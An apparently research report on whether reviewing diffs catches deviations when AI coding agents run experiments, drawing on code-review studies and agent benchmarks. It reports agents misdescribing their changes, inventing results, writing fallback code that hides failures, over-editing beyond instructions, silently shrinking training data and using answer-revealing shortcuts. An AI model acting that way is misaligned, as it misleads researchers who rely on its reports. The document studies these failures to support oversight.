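Agents usually describe their changes in words, and a busy reviewer may read only the description. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) found a clear mismatch between description and code in 406 of 23,247 pull requests (1.7%). The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot. Among 432 descriptions they judged at least partly wrong, the most common fault was claiming a change the agent hadn't made (45.4%), followed by understating how much had changed (22.0%).

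The 1.7% could be too high or too low for an audit. Many of the mismatched pull requests look like abandoned drafts. Maintainers merged only 28.3% of mismatched pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest, and about 0.6% of merged pull requests had a clear mismatch. But the automatic detector found only 55% of the mismatches that human annotators had identified in a test sample.

The detector also misses the mistakes that matter most in an experiment. It checks whether the description is long enough for the amount of code, whether the types of file it mentions really changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. If an agent writes "added label smoothing of 0.1" and the code has 0.01, the detector won't flag it. Ogenrwot and Businge used language models to compare the meaning of descriptions and diffs, and found that agents' descriptions match at least as well as people's, but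 one wrong digit would hardly affect that measure either.

Pham and Ghaleb found that agents describe individual commits better than people do but summarize whole pull requests slightly worse. This gives auditors a reason to read commit messages as well as the summary.

False claims that a change was made are particularly dangerous because they can hide an omission. If the description says early stopping is off, the reviewer has less reason to look for the default that turns it on. But a diff is also most useful in these cases, because a reviewer who looks for the line that turns early stopping off won't find it.

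### Changes that diffs display badly

Even a complete diff can be hard to read. Jupyter notebooks, which many researchers use for experiments, store outputs, images and run counters in the same file as the code. Rerunning a notebook can therefore change hundreds of lines, and an edit to the code is easy to miss among them. An agent can also run a notebook's cells in any order, and the final code doesn't show which order it used.

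A large change to a data file can produce a very small diff. Git treats many data files as binary and reports only that they differ. Projects that use Git LFS, an extension for large files, keep a small text pointer in the repository in place of the data. If an agent replaced an entire dataset, the diff would show two changed lines, the file's hash and its size.

When an agent moves a function to another file, an ordinary diff shows one block of removed lines and another of added lines. A reviewer has to compare the two to find out whether the agent also changed the code. Git can highlight moved lines with `--color-moved`, which helps if the agent moved the code without rewriting it.

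Agents sometimes write out a whole file again to change a few lines. If the new version also has different spacing, nearly every line can appear in the diff. Reviewers often deal with this by telling Git to ignore whitespace, but that is dangerous in Python, where indentation affects what the program does. Here is an invented example:

```
 for epoch in range(50):
     for batch in train_loader:
         train_step(batch)
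-        scheduler.step()
+    scheduler.step()
```

In the new code, the scheduler adjusts the learning rate once per epoch instead of after every batch, which could greatly change the training. The edit changes only whitespace, so it doesn't appear in a diff that ignores whitespace.

Ogenrwot and Businge warn that GitHub's API may cut off the diff of a very large change, so a tool that relies on the API could check only part of the change without the reviewer knowing.

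### Compared with a program written from scratch

If an agent writes the whole program, an auditor has to read all of it, including the data loading, the data split, the training loop and the scoring. Nobody has used any of this code before, so a familiar-looking function deserves no more trust than the rest. The agents in Askarbekuly and colleagues' first study started from an almost empty file and finished with programs of 202 to 486 lines. A complete experiment would need more code, because those programs didn't include the scoring, which the researchers supplied.

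If there was no old code, the auditor has more to read, but an old default or a forgotten settings file can't cause a deviation, although library defaults still can. If the program never turns early stopping on, the auditor can see that by reading it.

*AutoExperiment* is more useful for this comparison than the several benchmarks that ask agents to reproduce research from a paper alone, because it varies how much code the agent has to write. To build it, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (*From Reproduction to Replication*, 2025) took the code for four published papers and removed one to five functions at a time, averaging 26 lines each. The agent received the paper with its numerical results deleted, the remaining code and the command to run. It passed if all its results came within 5% of those from the original code.

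The best model passed 36.5% of the time with one function missing and 9.6% with two. With five missing, most models were close to zero. Compounding errors could explain much of this drop. If an agent independently has a 36.5% chance of getting each function right, it will get two right 13% of the time and five right less than 1% of the time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would do much better, but the same arithmetic applies at any success rate below 100%. Each additional function is another chance for the agent to make a mistake, and it also adds to what the auditor has to read.

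Most first attempts crashed. By debugging, the agents got an executable program in 29.1% of runs, but a correct one in only 18.6%. More than a third of the repaired programs therefore failed silently, running but giving wrong results.

*AutoExperiment* is an easy test of premise 1, however, because the agent is told which functions are missing. It never has to work out which parts of the code need to change, and omissions come from that step. The benchmark also measures how often agents succeed, not how long an auditor needs to detect a failure.

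No study directly compares auditing a diff with auditing a program written from scratch. A fair test would plant the same deviations in the same experiments, give some auditors a diff with its starting code and others a from-scratch program, and allow both groups the same time. Without such a test, the best available argument for diffs is that auditors have less to read.

Small diffs save an auditor the most reading when many experiments share the same starting code. Suppose an auditor reads all 630 lines of `train.py` once and then 100 diffs of 10 lines each. That comes to 1,630 lines, while 100 separate 630-line programs would come to 63,000. Reading `prepare.py` too would add little, since the auditor only does it once. For a single experiment the advantage is much smaller. An auditor who doesn't know the repository may have to read most of it to judge a 10-line diff, and if the repository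 is large, a short program written from scratch could be quicker to check.

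## What human reviewers find when they read a diff

Premise 2 is that a reviewer who reads the diff notices departures from the intended method. The best available evidence on *r*, the share of visible deviations that a reviewer catches, comes from research on how well programmers review each other's diffs. This research used code from a web browser, an operating system, a text editor, a small video game and a library's reservation system, but no experiments written by agents.

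### From inspecting programs to reviewing changes

Michael Fagan introduced formal code inspection in 1976. A trained moderator led a small team through finished code in a face-to-face meeting, using written checklists, and the code couldn't move on until someone had verified every correction. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites Fagan's report that inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing began, and traces how review changed afterwards. In the 1990s, Votta found that inspectors noticed most defects while preparing alone, so the meetings added little. Volunteers on projects such as Linux and Apache couldn't meet, so they emailed each other patches. GitHub launched in 2008 and made the pull request popular.

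Over time, code review shifted from examining a piece of a program to examining a change. Reviewers are no longer given the unchanged code, though they can usually still open it.

Kamalı and colleagues recount that Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found reviewers also put much of their effort into sharing knowledge and improving the design. At Microsoft, only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect. In two open-source projects, 75% of the changes that reviewers prompted made the code easier to maintain, and 25% affected what it did. An auditor has little use for a comment about a variable's name, so a long discussion under a pull request is weak evidence that anyone has checked the method. These percentages don't measure how many defects reviewers catch, because a reviewer who caught every defect could still write mostly about names.

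### Where the Mozilla figure comes from

*Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) is often cited for its finding that 54% of code reviews at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, missed bugs. The researchers collected the changes that developers made to Mozilla's main repository in 2013 and used the SZZ algorithm to trace bug fixes back to earlier commits. They counted a review as having missed a bug if a fix led back to a commit the reviewer had approved, which happened in 15,188 of 28,127 reviews.

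The count is probably too high in one respect, because Mozilla's bug tracker also holds requests for new features and documentation. The researchers couldn't separate these from bugs, so they treated every change as a bug fix. If a developer rewrote a correct line to add a feature, the earlier review of that line could be counted as a failure. But SZZ ignores added lines, so it misses many omissions. Two earlier studies of Mozilla, both using data from before 2005, put the share of bug-introducing changes at 30% and 42%, which suggests how much such figures depend on the details of the method.

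We could not calculate *r* even from an exact figure of 54%, because that is the share of reviews that miss at least one bug, not the share of bugs missed. If every change starts with one bug and reviewers catch 46% of bugs, 54% of reviews miss something. The same is true if every change starts with three bugs and reviewers catch 77% of them, because the chance of catching all three is 0.77³, or 46%. Kononenko and colleagues could see only the bugs that got through, so their data are consistent with either poor reviewers and few bugs per change or good reviewers and many bugs per change.

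The same problem affects their finding that reviewers miss more bugs in larger changes and in changes to more files, since a larger change probably has more bugs to begin with. The problem is less serious for two other findings. Reviewers with long queues of waiting requests missed more bugs, and reviewers who had done more reviews missed fewer. These effects are small, as the statistical models explained only 12% to 17% of the variation, but the effect of long queues should still concern anyone who has a hundred diffs to review.

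### Size, mixing and order

To measure *r*, researchers have to know how many defects the code contains, which is easiest if they plant the defects themselves. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, gave 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, three changes to the text editor jEdit to review. Reviewers saw 31 lines of new code in the small change, and 233 and 490 in the two large ones. Each change contained between three and ten defects.

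To compare small and large changes fairly, the researchers used the same kind of defect in both, a function call with its arguments in the wrong order. The small change had one such swap, in a call to a function that moves a column. The function expects the old position and then the new one, but the call supplies the new one first. One of the two large changes had two swaps, and the other had none. Developers were significantly more likely to notice the swap in the small change than the two in the large change.

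This experiment comes closest to testing whether *r* is larger than *s*, the share that a reviewer catches in a program written from scratch, and its result favors the diff. But everyone reviewed the small change first, when they were freshest, although they were also least used to the code then. And 42 of the 92 people who started dropped out, so those who finished may have been unusually patient.

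A change can also be hard to read because it does two things at once. An agent that over-edits produces this kind of diff, for example by tidying the data loader while it adds label smoothing. Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*. They made two changes to a Pac-Man game of about 3,000 lines, one adding a new behavior for an enemy and the other reorganizing existing code, with three planted defects. Of the 28 participants, a mix of professional developers and graduate students, half got both changes in one pull request and half got them in two.

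| | One mixed request | Two separate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found (of 42 possible) | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. Separating the changes raised precision from 77% (20 of 26 reported problems) to 94% (17 of 18) and had no detectable effect on recall. Seven false alarms among 28 people is very little data, and the researchers ran several tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, so I would not put much weight on the exact sizes. Still, separate commits took reviewers no extra time, and an agent can produce them with almost no effort.

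The two groups of reviewers together found only 44% of the defects, even though they had just trained by adding features to the same game and the changes came to about 100 lines.

Nobody has shown that the order of the files matters, and it seems to matter less than one might expect. Reviewers tend to follow the order they are given. Bacchelli (2022) reports that in more than half of reviews, the reviewer began with the file shown first, and that almost 40% of moves between files went to the next one in the list. Baum and colleagues compared an order that keeps related code together with one that scatters it. The results favoured the grouped order but were not statistically significant, and the experiment had fewer participants than planned.

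### Defects that need code from elsewhere

For an audit, the most important research concerns defects that a reader can't recognize from the text in front of them because the information needed is spread through the software. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000), in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, called these defects delocalized, borrowing the idea from research on how programmers understand code. That research had found that people who see only fragments of a plan guess the rest from whatever is nearby, and often guess wrong.

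In the first experiment in Dunsmore (2002), *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code*, 41 computer science students inspected about 200 lines of Java from a larger library system. They already knew the general system, had up to two hours, and could consult the rest of the code. The 200 lines came in two versions with ten defects each, and the students found 65% of the defects on average.

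One of the defects was in a method that deletes old reservations. Slightly simplified, the faulty line was:

```
if (today.after(reservations.elementAt(i)))
```

The method `after` compares two dates, but this line passes it a reservation instead of the reservation's date. Java accepts any object there, so the program compiles and runs. But `after` returns false every time, because a reservation isn't a date, and the old reservations stay in the system. Nothing on the line looks wrong. To see the problem, a reader has to know what the list contains, what `after` accepts and that a reservation has a separate method for getting its date, all of which are defined elsewhere. Half the students who had this defect in their code found it.

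Nine of the 20 defects needed information from outside the 200 lines. Here are the detection rates for all 20:

| Information needed | Share of students who found each defect | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the 200 lines (11 defects) | 100, 94, 89, 87, 87, 83, 74, 74, 67, 48, 33% | 76% |
| Outside the 200 lines (9 defects) | 100, 91, 74, 50, 50, 48, 42, 0, 0% | 51% |

The 25-point gap is partly due to a single very subtle mistake, deleting items from a list while stepping through it, which nobody found in either version. Without those two zero scores, the average detection rate for defects that needed outside information rises to 65% and the gap shrinks to 11 points. With so few defects, either figure could easily be wrong. The pattern is clearer among the eight defects with detection rates of 50% or less, six of which needed outside information.

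However, students almost always found two of the defects that needed outside information (100% and 91%), because the code contradicted both a diagram they had been given and what they knew about how libraries work. They found a third defect 74% of the time, since they could guess it from reasonable assumptions about the method. So a reader can catch a delocalized defect without tracing it through the program if another source gives them a firm expectation of what the code should do.

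Spending more time on the same 200 lines didn't help much. After the first hour, students found an average of only half a defect more each. The students who found the most defects took 71 minutes, and those who found the fewest took 89. Most students read from top to bottom. The three defects they tended to find out of sequence, apparently on a second pass, were each found by half the students or fewer.

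Dunsmore estimates that following every reference could easily turn 200 lines of code into 2,000 lines to read. Inspectors therefore look up only what they think they need, and they risk not checking assumptions that seem obviously true.

Students aren't professional reviewers, but a small survey of professionals gave similar results. Of the 13 respondents, 12 said that the information about troublesome defects was spread across several classes, the units into which Java code is divided. Six said that missing code caused trouble.

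Baum and colleagues found that limited working memory, the short-term store people use to combine pieces of information, is one reason such defects are hard to find even when every relevant line is on the screen. They measured the working memory of 45 of their participants by having them remember letters while doing arithmetic. Participants with more working memory found more delocalized defects, with a moderate correlation, but had almost no advantage on other defects. The swapped arguments are an example of a delocalized defect, since a reviewer has to remember the order in one place while reading another.

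Every delocalized defect in that experiment lay entirely within the diff, and participants could not open any other code. The result therefore covers only the difficulty of connecting two changed lines. It doesn't cover the difficulty of realizing that an unchanged file needs to be read. To catch a deviation that depends on a default in an unchanged file, a reviewer has to think to read that file and then connect the default to the changed line.

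### Evidence from Chromium OS

Planted defects may differ from the ones programmers make. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) studied real defects from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. It borrowed the case-control design from medicine, where researchers compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't. The study compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one.

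| Security defect | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Improper access control | 8 | 58 |
| Improper checking of input | 9 | 72 |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |

A reviewer can recognize a dangerous function by its name, but noticing that a program uses memory after releasing it requires knowing where the release happens, which may be in a different file. Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch problems that are visible in a few lines of context and miss those that require a wider view of the code or running it.

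The researchers gathered the catches and the misses separately, so the totals reflect how they searched as well as how reviewers performed, and the 5% in the last row is not a detection rate. To find the catches, they searched review comments for 105 keywords, including the names of some dangerous functions, which must have favored that category. The misses came from the bug tracker and include only defects that someone eventually discovered. I think these search methods could explain some of the contrast between the top and bottom of the table, but the contrast is too large for them to explain all of it.

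Reviewers were also less likely to catch a defect when the change touched more directories. The odds of a catch fell by about a quarter with each additional directory (odds ratio 0.76), which made directory count the strongest predictor in the model. But the numbers of directories, files and lines touched were so closely correlated that the researchers kept only the directory count, so the effect could come from how scattered a change is or from how big it is. A two-line experiment diff that touches `configs/` and `src/` is scattered but small, and we can't tell from the Chromium OS data how hard it would be to review.

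### What reviewers look up

Reviewers know that the diff isn't enough and look for more information. In 2012, Tao and colleagues asked professional developers what they need to know about a change, and the most important answer was the reason for it. According to di Biase and colleagues, the list also included whether the change works as expected, what other code refers to the changed parts, and how code that calls a changed function handles the new version.

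Di Biase and colleagues used these questions to label what their participants did in screen recordings. People who received the changes separately opened more related files, and the researchers suggest that this explains why they raised fewer false alarms. Their counts only partly support this. Reviewers who looked up related code before reaching a verdict found 25 defects and raised four false alarms, while those who went straight from the purpose of the change to its correctness found 12 and raised three. The difference in precision, 86% against 80%, is too small to be meaningful with so few cases. But reviewers did look at other code before identifying two thirds of the defects they found.

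Most of the questions on Tao's list start from a changed line and work outwards to related code. This works when other code overrides the changed line. A reviewer who sees `epochs: 50` and asks what else sets `epochs` will find the dataset's settings file, which sets it to 30. But an omission leaves no changed line to start from. Asking what code uses the new loss function, for example, won't lead to the early-stopping default. The reviewer would have to start from the instruction and ask which code carries out each part of it. That question isn't on the list, probably because pull requests seldom come with a complete specification.

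That may also be why so few of the review comments in Farrag's data named code outside the change. Reviewers have to attach a comment somewhere, and review tools offer them the changed lines.

### Whether this applies to research code

Experiment diffs should in some ways be easier to review than the code in these studies. Many are shorter than the 31-line change that Baum and colleagues used as their small one. Dunsmore's students reviewed about two and a half lines a minute. At that pace, a ten-line diff would take four minutes, while all 630 lines of Karpathy's `train.py` would take more than four hours.

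An experiment also comes with a stated method. This could matter more than length, because a firm expectation let Dunsmore's students catch defects they could not have worked out from the code. A researcher who asked for a smoothing value of 0.1 has that kind of expectation when reading a diff that sets it to 0.01.

Reviewers can also use the intended method as a checklist. Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves of the University of Zurich ran an experiment with 70 participants which, according to Horizons, shows that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient. Dunsmore warns that ordinary checklists encourage people to read locally, and reviewers can answer the typical questions, such as whether every file is properly closed, from the code in front of them. But if the method requires early stopping to be off and the diff doesn't show whether it is, the reviewer has to open another file.

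An agent's diff is harder to audit when the reviewer doesn't know the code. Reviewers at Mozilla and Chromium OS often know it well, and this helps them. In the Chromium OS data, reviewers who had done a larger share of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch a defect in it. Those with more general reviewing experience were less likely to, which contradicts the Mozilla result, so knowing the particular file may be what matters. A researcher who has downloaded another group's repository and handed it to an agent may never have read most of it, though the agent may well have.

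People in an experiment on finding defects also expect to find some. A researcher reading a clean ten-line diff with a plausible score doesn't expect any, and may want the score to be right. For both reasons, the detection rates in these studies, 65% for Dunsmore's students and 44% for the Pac-Man reviewers, could be higher than in ordinary audits. If 60% of deviations show in the diff and reviewers detect those at the same rates as in the studies, they would find 39% or 26% of all deviations.

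The other difference is what happens after a miss. Software bugs tend to come to light, because a program crashes or a user complains, and researchers could only count the misses at Mozilla and Chromium OS because somebody had later fixed them. A wrong data split produces no crash and no complaint. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to choose the learning rate on validation data and then report accuracy on the test set. The agent adds these lines:

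```
+for lr in [0.1, 0.03, 0.01]:
+    model = train(lr)
+    scores[lr] = evaluate(model, load_split("val"))
```

They do exactly what the researcher asked. But the dataset came with only two files, and years ago the repository's author wrote this in `data.py`:

```
SPLITS = {"train": "train.csv", "val": "test.csv", "test": "test.csv"}
```

The agent has therefore chosen the learning rate on the test set. As with the reservation that isn't a date, the line looks fine unless you know what a name refers to. The diff contains that name, `load_split`, and a reviewer who opened `data.py` would see the problem within seconds. But "val" is the usual name for a validation set, so the reviewer has little reason to check, and the only symptom is a test score that is slightly too good.

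## What agents get wrong when they extend existing research code

Premise 3, that everything outside the diff already implements the rest of the method, can be false when an agent misunderstands the existing code. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to give agents real repositories and compare the outcome with a known correct result.

### Twelve extensions with known answers

*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on extending the code of 12 published papers, mostly about language models. Its results were last updated in April 2026. For each paper, an expert first confirmed that the original code reproduced the published results, then programmed an extension, recorded the numbers it produced and wrote an instruction for the agent. One task is to retrain a model without early stopping. Another builds on a paper that tested whether language models can learn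 an invented word from its definition. The agent has to replace the invented words with existing English ones to see whether their old meanings interfere.

The agent receives the paper, the repository and the instruction, and returns a patch, a diff that a program can apply to the starting code. Edwards and colleagues applied each patch and ran the resulting program with fixed hardware and library versions. If the program had no random variation, its results had to match the expert's exactly. Otherwise, the results had to fall within two standard deviations of the average of five expert runs. The researchers saw no incorrect program pass and no correct one fail.

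Each agent made 60 runs, five per task. The best agent in the main test used Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands, a framework that carries out the model's commands, and succeeded in 33% of its runs. Claude 4.5 Opus, added later, reached 42% in the same framework.

An auditor should worry most about programs that finish and give a wrong result. Edwards and colleagues counted 6 of these silent errors for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 24 for its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. Their results for the individual tasks imply a smaller increase, from 11 runs to 21:

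| Model in OpenHands | Correct result | Wrong result | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16 | 11 | 33 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 25 | 20 | 15 |

(The published figures list three of the correct Claude 4.5 Opus runs as not having finished. The table counts them as correct.)

The newer models improved mostly by crashing less, and the results they produced were no more likely to be correct. Among programs that produced a result, the result was wrong in 41% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 51% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 44% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Silent errors made up a quarter of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and more than half of the other two models', so a researcher who relied on crashes to reveal problems would have missed a larger share of the newer models' failures.

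Current agents would probably do much better. All three models are now old, and none was allowed to run Python, so they couldn't test their own work. Running the code would have exposed many of the crashes, but it does little to reveal errors that produce believable numbers.

### Where the mistakes were

Edwards and colleagues examined by hand the silent errors of their two best agents, which both used OpenHands, one with Claude 4 Sonnet and the other with GPT-5. Mistakes in the program's logic were about twice as common as wrong values, such as an incorrect file path or hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training, like the learning rate). They rated 16 errors as needing a small local fix, 4 as needing a local change to the logic, and 4 as needing a broader revision. Finding a fault could be much harder than repairing it, and even the experts who had written the correct solutions could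 not always trace the cause.

Many of the medium and hard cases came from over-editing. The researchers had told agents to keep everything else constant, but agents changed irrelevant prompts and program options and added faulty exception handling. In one task, Claude 4 Sonnet changed a metadata field in a settings file, and one version of the experiment included that field in the model's input. In another, GPT-5 changed the path of an output file, so the evaluation scripts couldn't find the results.

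The most misleading errors came from fallback code. One task required the agents to alter English sentences using rules that no known language follows, then compare how well a model learns the altered and ordinary versions. Both agents misused a library's class for representing sentence structure, and the call failed. But their code caught the error and returned the sentence structure from the original paper, so the program kept running without the requested change.

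GPT-5 made a similar mistake in a task about translating programs. It had to measure how complex each program was, but its code looked for the library's output in the wrong place and recorded 0.0 whenever it found nothing. The final results were identical to the original paper's. A researcher who didn't know about the fallback could easily have concluded that complexity makes no difference.

Edwards and colleagues do not classify errors by where they sit relative to the diff. The following sorting into the four places is this report's own, and it relies on their short descriptions:

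| Error | Place |
|---|---|
| Wrong value for a setting that the instruction specifies | A changed line that contradicts the instruction |
| Changed metadata field | A changed line that contradicts the instruction to leave other things alone |
| Changed output path | A changed line that contradicts the instruction to leave other things alone |
| Misused class, with the old sentence structure as a fallback | A changed line that looks right but fails because of other code |
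| Complexity recorded as 0.0 | A changed line that looks right but fails because of other code |

The last two are a slightly loose fit, because the other code is in a library and not in the repository.

None of these errors is clearly an omission or a problem with the environment. That favours auditing by diff, since a reviewer of the patch would at least have had the faulty lines in view. But the benchmark leaves unusually little room for errors outside the patch. The experts pinned the library versions and confirmed that the starting code worked. They also explained any necessary hyperparameters that the paper and the README didn't cover, so agents had fewer hidden settings to discover than in ordinary research. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions are clearer and more informative than those a human researcher usually gets.

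The experts also knew that something was wrong only because they had the correct number, which a researcher who asks an agent for a new experiment doesn't have. Without it, the reviewer of the sentence-structure patch would have seen a new function and apparently careful error handling, and might well have approved both. The errors in this benchmark are therefore evidence that most deviations can be seen in the diff, but they don't show how many of those a reviewer would catch.

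### Why an untouched file proves little

A reviewer might hope to find omissions by listing the files that an extension ought to change and checking whether the agent changed them. Edwards and colleagues calculated something close to this, called file recall:

File recall = files edited by both the agent and the expert / files edited by the expert

An agent can succeed without changing every file the expert changed. In the early-stopping task, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus each succeeded in all five runs, with an average file recall (the share of the expert's changed files that the agent also changed) of 0.6 and 0.5 respectively. In a task about instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions), Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in two of five runs without editing any of the expert's files.

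A program often has several places where an agent could make the same change. To turn off early stopping, an agent could edit the default in the training code, change a configuration file, or write a new launch script that overrides both. An untouched file is therefore evidence of an omission only if nothing else in the final program makes the intended change.

High file recall doesn't mean the code is correct either. GPT-5 also attempted the early-stopping task in aider, a simpler framework that doesn't let the model explore the repository as it works. In all five runs, it edited every file that the expert had edited. Three of the programs finished, and none gave the right result.

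### Defaults

A default value is easy to get wrong because the code that relies on it often doesn't mention it. An agent that doesn't open the function or library where the default is set has to guess, and it will most likely guess the value that was most common in its training data.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, saw this tendency repeatedly. They had a series of agents plan four machine-learning projects and another agent, Claude Code, carry out the experiments. Three projects failed, and a conference for AI-written research accepted a paper from the fourth.

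One of the failed projects used Hanabi, a cooperative card game that researchers use to study teamwork between AI systems. The agent had instructions to search for the most recent version of the software, but it skipped the search and installed a well-known package that nobody maintains any more. Even after the researchers told it to use an alternative, it went back to the old package when it ran into other errors, because it blamed them on the unfamiliar import. The import line for the old package would look normal in a diff, and a reviewer who knew that package might find it more reassuring than the correct one.

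In another project, the agent had to compare a new method with Dreamer, an established method whose original code uses the TensorFlow library. The agent took the prompt's mention of modern machine-learning practice as a reason to rewrite Dreamer in PyTorch. During the rewrite it replaced the real rewards with zeros, so the part of the model that learns from rewards had nothing to learn. The Dreamer baseline ended up 95% below its published performance, so almost any new method would look like an improvement over it.

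Trehan and Chopra's evidence comes from four projects with models from 2025, and they did not measure how often each problem occurred. Much of the code was also new, so the cases show what agents assume when they write research code but give only indirect evidence of what they assume about existing code.

Agents can find a default when the instruction points to it. The early-stopping task in RExBench asks for only one thing, and the two Claude models with the best results did it every time. The invented image-classifier example, in which the agent overlooked the default, may therefore be too pessimistic for a short instruction. The greater danger is a default that matters to the method but that the instruction doesn't mention.

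### Configuration files

Because other files and the launch command can override a configuration file, finding out which value a run will use takes an agent more effort than writing the value directly into the code. Trehan and Chopra report that their agent declared its own hyperparameters in the code, with comments, instead of looking up the values in the plan. Eventually, the researchers could hardly tell which settings each experiment had used. They then created a configuration file and mentioned it in every prompt. This helped, but the agent still sometimes ignored its instructions.

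Here is an invented example of how such a change might look:

```
-optimizer = Adam(model.parameters(), lr=cfg.learning_rate)
+learning_rate = 1e-3  # standard value for this model
+optimizer = Adam(model.parameters(), lr=learning_rate)
```

If the configuration file sets the learning rate to 1e-4, the model now trains at ten times the intended rate. The file hasn't changed, so anyone who checks it later will believe the rate was 1e-4. A reviewer of the diff has a good chance of catching this error, because the removed line shows that the value used to come from the configuration file. If the agent had written a new training script with the same two added lines, the diff would have no removed line to show this.

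Agents also misreport configurations they wrote themselves. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 39 papers each and compared every paper with its code and results. They found mismatches in 5% of the papers by Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code. Some papers reported hyperparameters that differed from the configuration, described components that the code didn't contain, or invented results. Misreported settings therefore account for only part of these percentages.

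In 24% of the papers, the experiments departed from the agent's own plan, for example by omitting a baseline that the plan had named. A reader can detect such an omission only by checking the plan. The agents in this study started from scratch, so they had no inherited settings to misread. But if an agent makes mistakes with its own configuration, it is unlikely to make fewer with someone else's.

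Sometimes the agent reads the configuration correctly, but the configuration is wrong. *ReproBridge* (2026), a project on making research code reproducible, describes a paper that reports a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ but whose code uses 10⁻³. If the researcher asked for the paper's method, leaving the code's value unchanged is a deviation, as with the forecasting repositories that drop test items. An automated search found 238 contradictions of various kinds between papers and their code. People have not checked these findings, and many of the contradictions may have little effect on the results. But they are a direct problem for premise 3, because the unchanged code in these repositories may never have implemented the published method.

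### Data splits

Agents often have to infer what data contains from little more than names. Judging by its name, a column called "prompt" probably contains everything the model should see. To check, the agent has to look at the data, and the program will usually run even if it doesn't.

Trehan and Chopra give an example from their successful project, which tested a way to detect attempts to get around a language model's safety training. Some prompts in HarmBench, one of their datasets, make sense only with a separate context field. The agent assumed the usual format of a prompt and a response, and at first ignored the context. A program that omits the context still runs on every item, but the model receives a different question from the one the dataset's creators intended.

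Leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training, is a more serious problem. *Beyond the Text* covers 96 repositories written by agents, 28 of which had at least one inconsistency between the code and the accompanying claims. Seven had data or label leakage, and ten had code that differed substantially from the described method. In eight repositories, the reported numbers were reproducible even though the code contradicted the claims, so rerunning the experiment would not have exposed the contradiction.

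In most of these cases, agents wrote the code themselves, as they did with the Codex programs that memorized the verses they were tested on, which began as an almost empty file. The mislabelled `data.py` example is similar, except that the agent inherited the faulty split. Agents that get splits wrong in their own code seem unlikely to be good at noticing wrong splits in an old repository, but this is only an inference.

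One well-documented failure involves inherited data code. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, describes a run in which the agent used a repository's own program to convert a robotics dataset. The installed versions of two pieces of simulation software were incompatible, and the converter silently produced faulty data. The agent trained a model on this data and didn't discover until round 233 that replaying the saved actions failed to reproduce the original demonstration. It then used the rest of its budget on the problem.

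The fault came from running the old code in a new environment, which is the fourth place a deviation can occur. Neither the agent's edits nor the converter's code contained a wrong line that a reviewer could have pointed to. The agent did eventually test the data and find the fault, so agents don't always continue past a problem.

Agents can also use the wrong data without misreading anything. Yu and colleagues found that agents under pressure from limited memory or time silently train on less data or for fewer steps. This usually requires changing a line of code, so the diff exposes it fairly well. But if the repository already has an option for a small trial dataset, the agent can select it in the launch command without changing the code.

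### Evaluation scripts

To use an evaluation script properly, an agent has to know how the script handles its input as well as what it calculates. The script may look for a file in a particular folder, require answers in a certain format, or count a missing answer as wrong. GPT-5's change to the output path in RExBench is the simplest kind of failure. The scripts found no results, so at least nobody could mistake the outcome for a real score.

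Trehan and Chopra saw subtler problems in long sessions, where their agent misremembered functions it had defined at the start, called them with the wrong arguments and ended up with inconsistent metric calculations. The old function was correct and the new call looked plausible, so a reviewer would have had to read both to catch the error.

A working evaluation script can also produce a meaningless score. In one shortcut that Yu and colleagues describe, part of the model fails to learn, and the agent replaces it with a lookup rule or a function that already has the answer. The program then gets a good score from the unchanged script without having learned anything. The diff shows the replacement, but the reviewer has to recognize that the new function has access to the answers.

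Some repositories don't contain their evaluation script. *Rollout Cards* (2026), which surveyed how 50 repositories count failed runs, excluded OpenHands because the project keeps its evaluation code in a separate repository. An agent that works only in the main repository can't see the code that will score its output. A diff of the main repository can't show changes to that code either, so two runs with identical diffs could be scored by different versions of the script.

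Two of the best-known evaluation problems arose in research by people before agents did this work, so they are useful as history but not as evidence of what agents get wrong. BLEU scores a machine translation by counting the short word sequences it shares with a human translation, so the score depends on how the program splits text into words and whether it ignores capital letters. FID measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones after resizing them all to a standard size, which software libraries do in slightly different ways. Researchers could therefore report different scores for the same translations or images under the same metric name.

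An agent could repeat either mistake by switching to a more familiar library. The diff would show the switch, but a reviewer would need to know that the choice of library affects the score. If the agent left the old script unchanged and compared its score with one from another paper, the diff would not show the mistake.

### Whether unfamiliar code is the cause

A common explanation for these errors is that agents struggle with code unlike the code they saw in training. Karpathy made a similar complaint about nanochat, and the Hanabi case fits this explanation well. If this is right, researchers could rely on diffs for popular, conventional repositories and be more careful with obscure ones.

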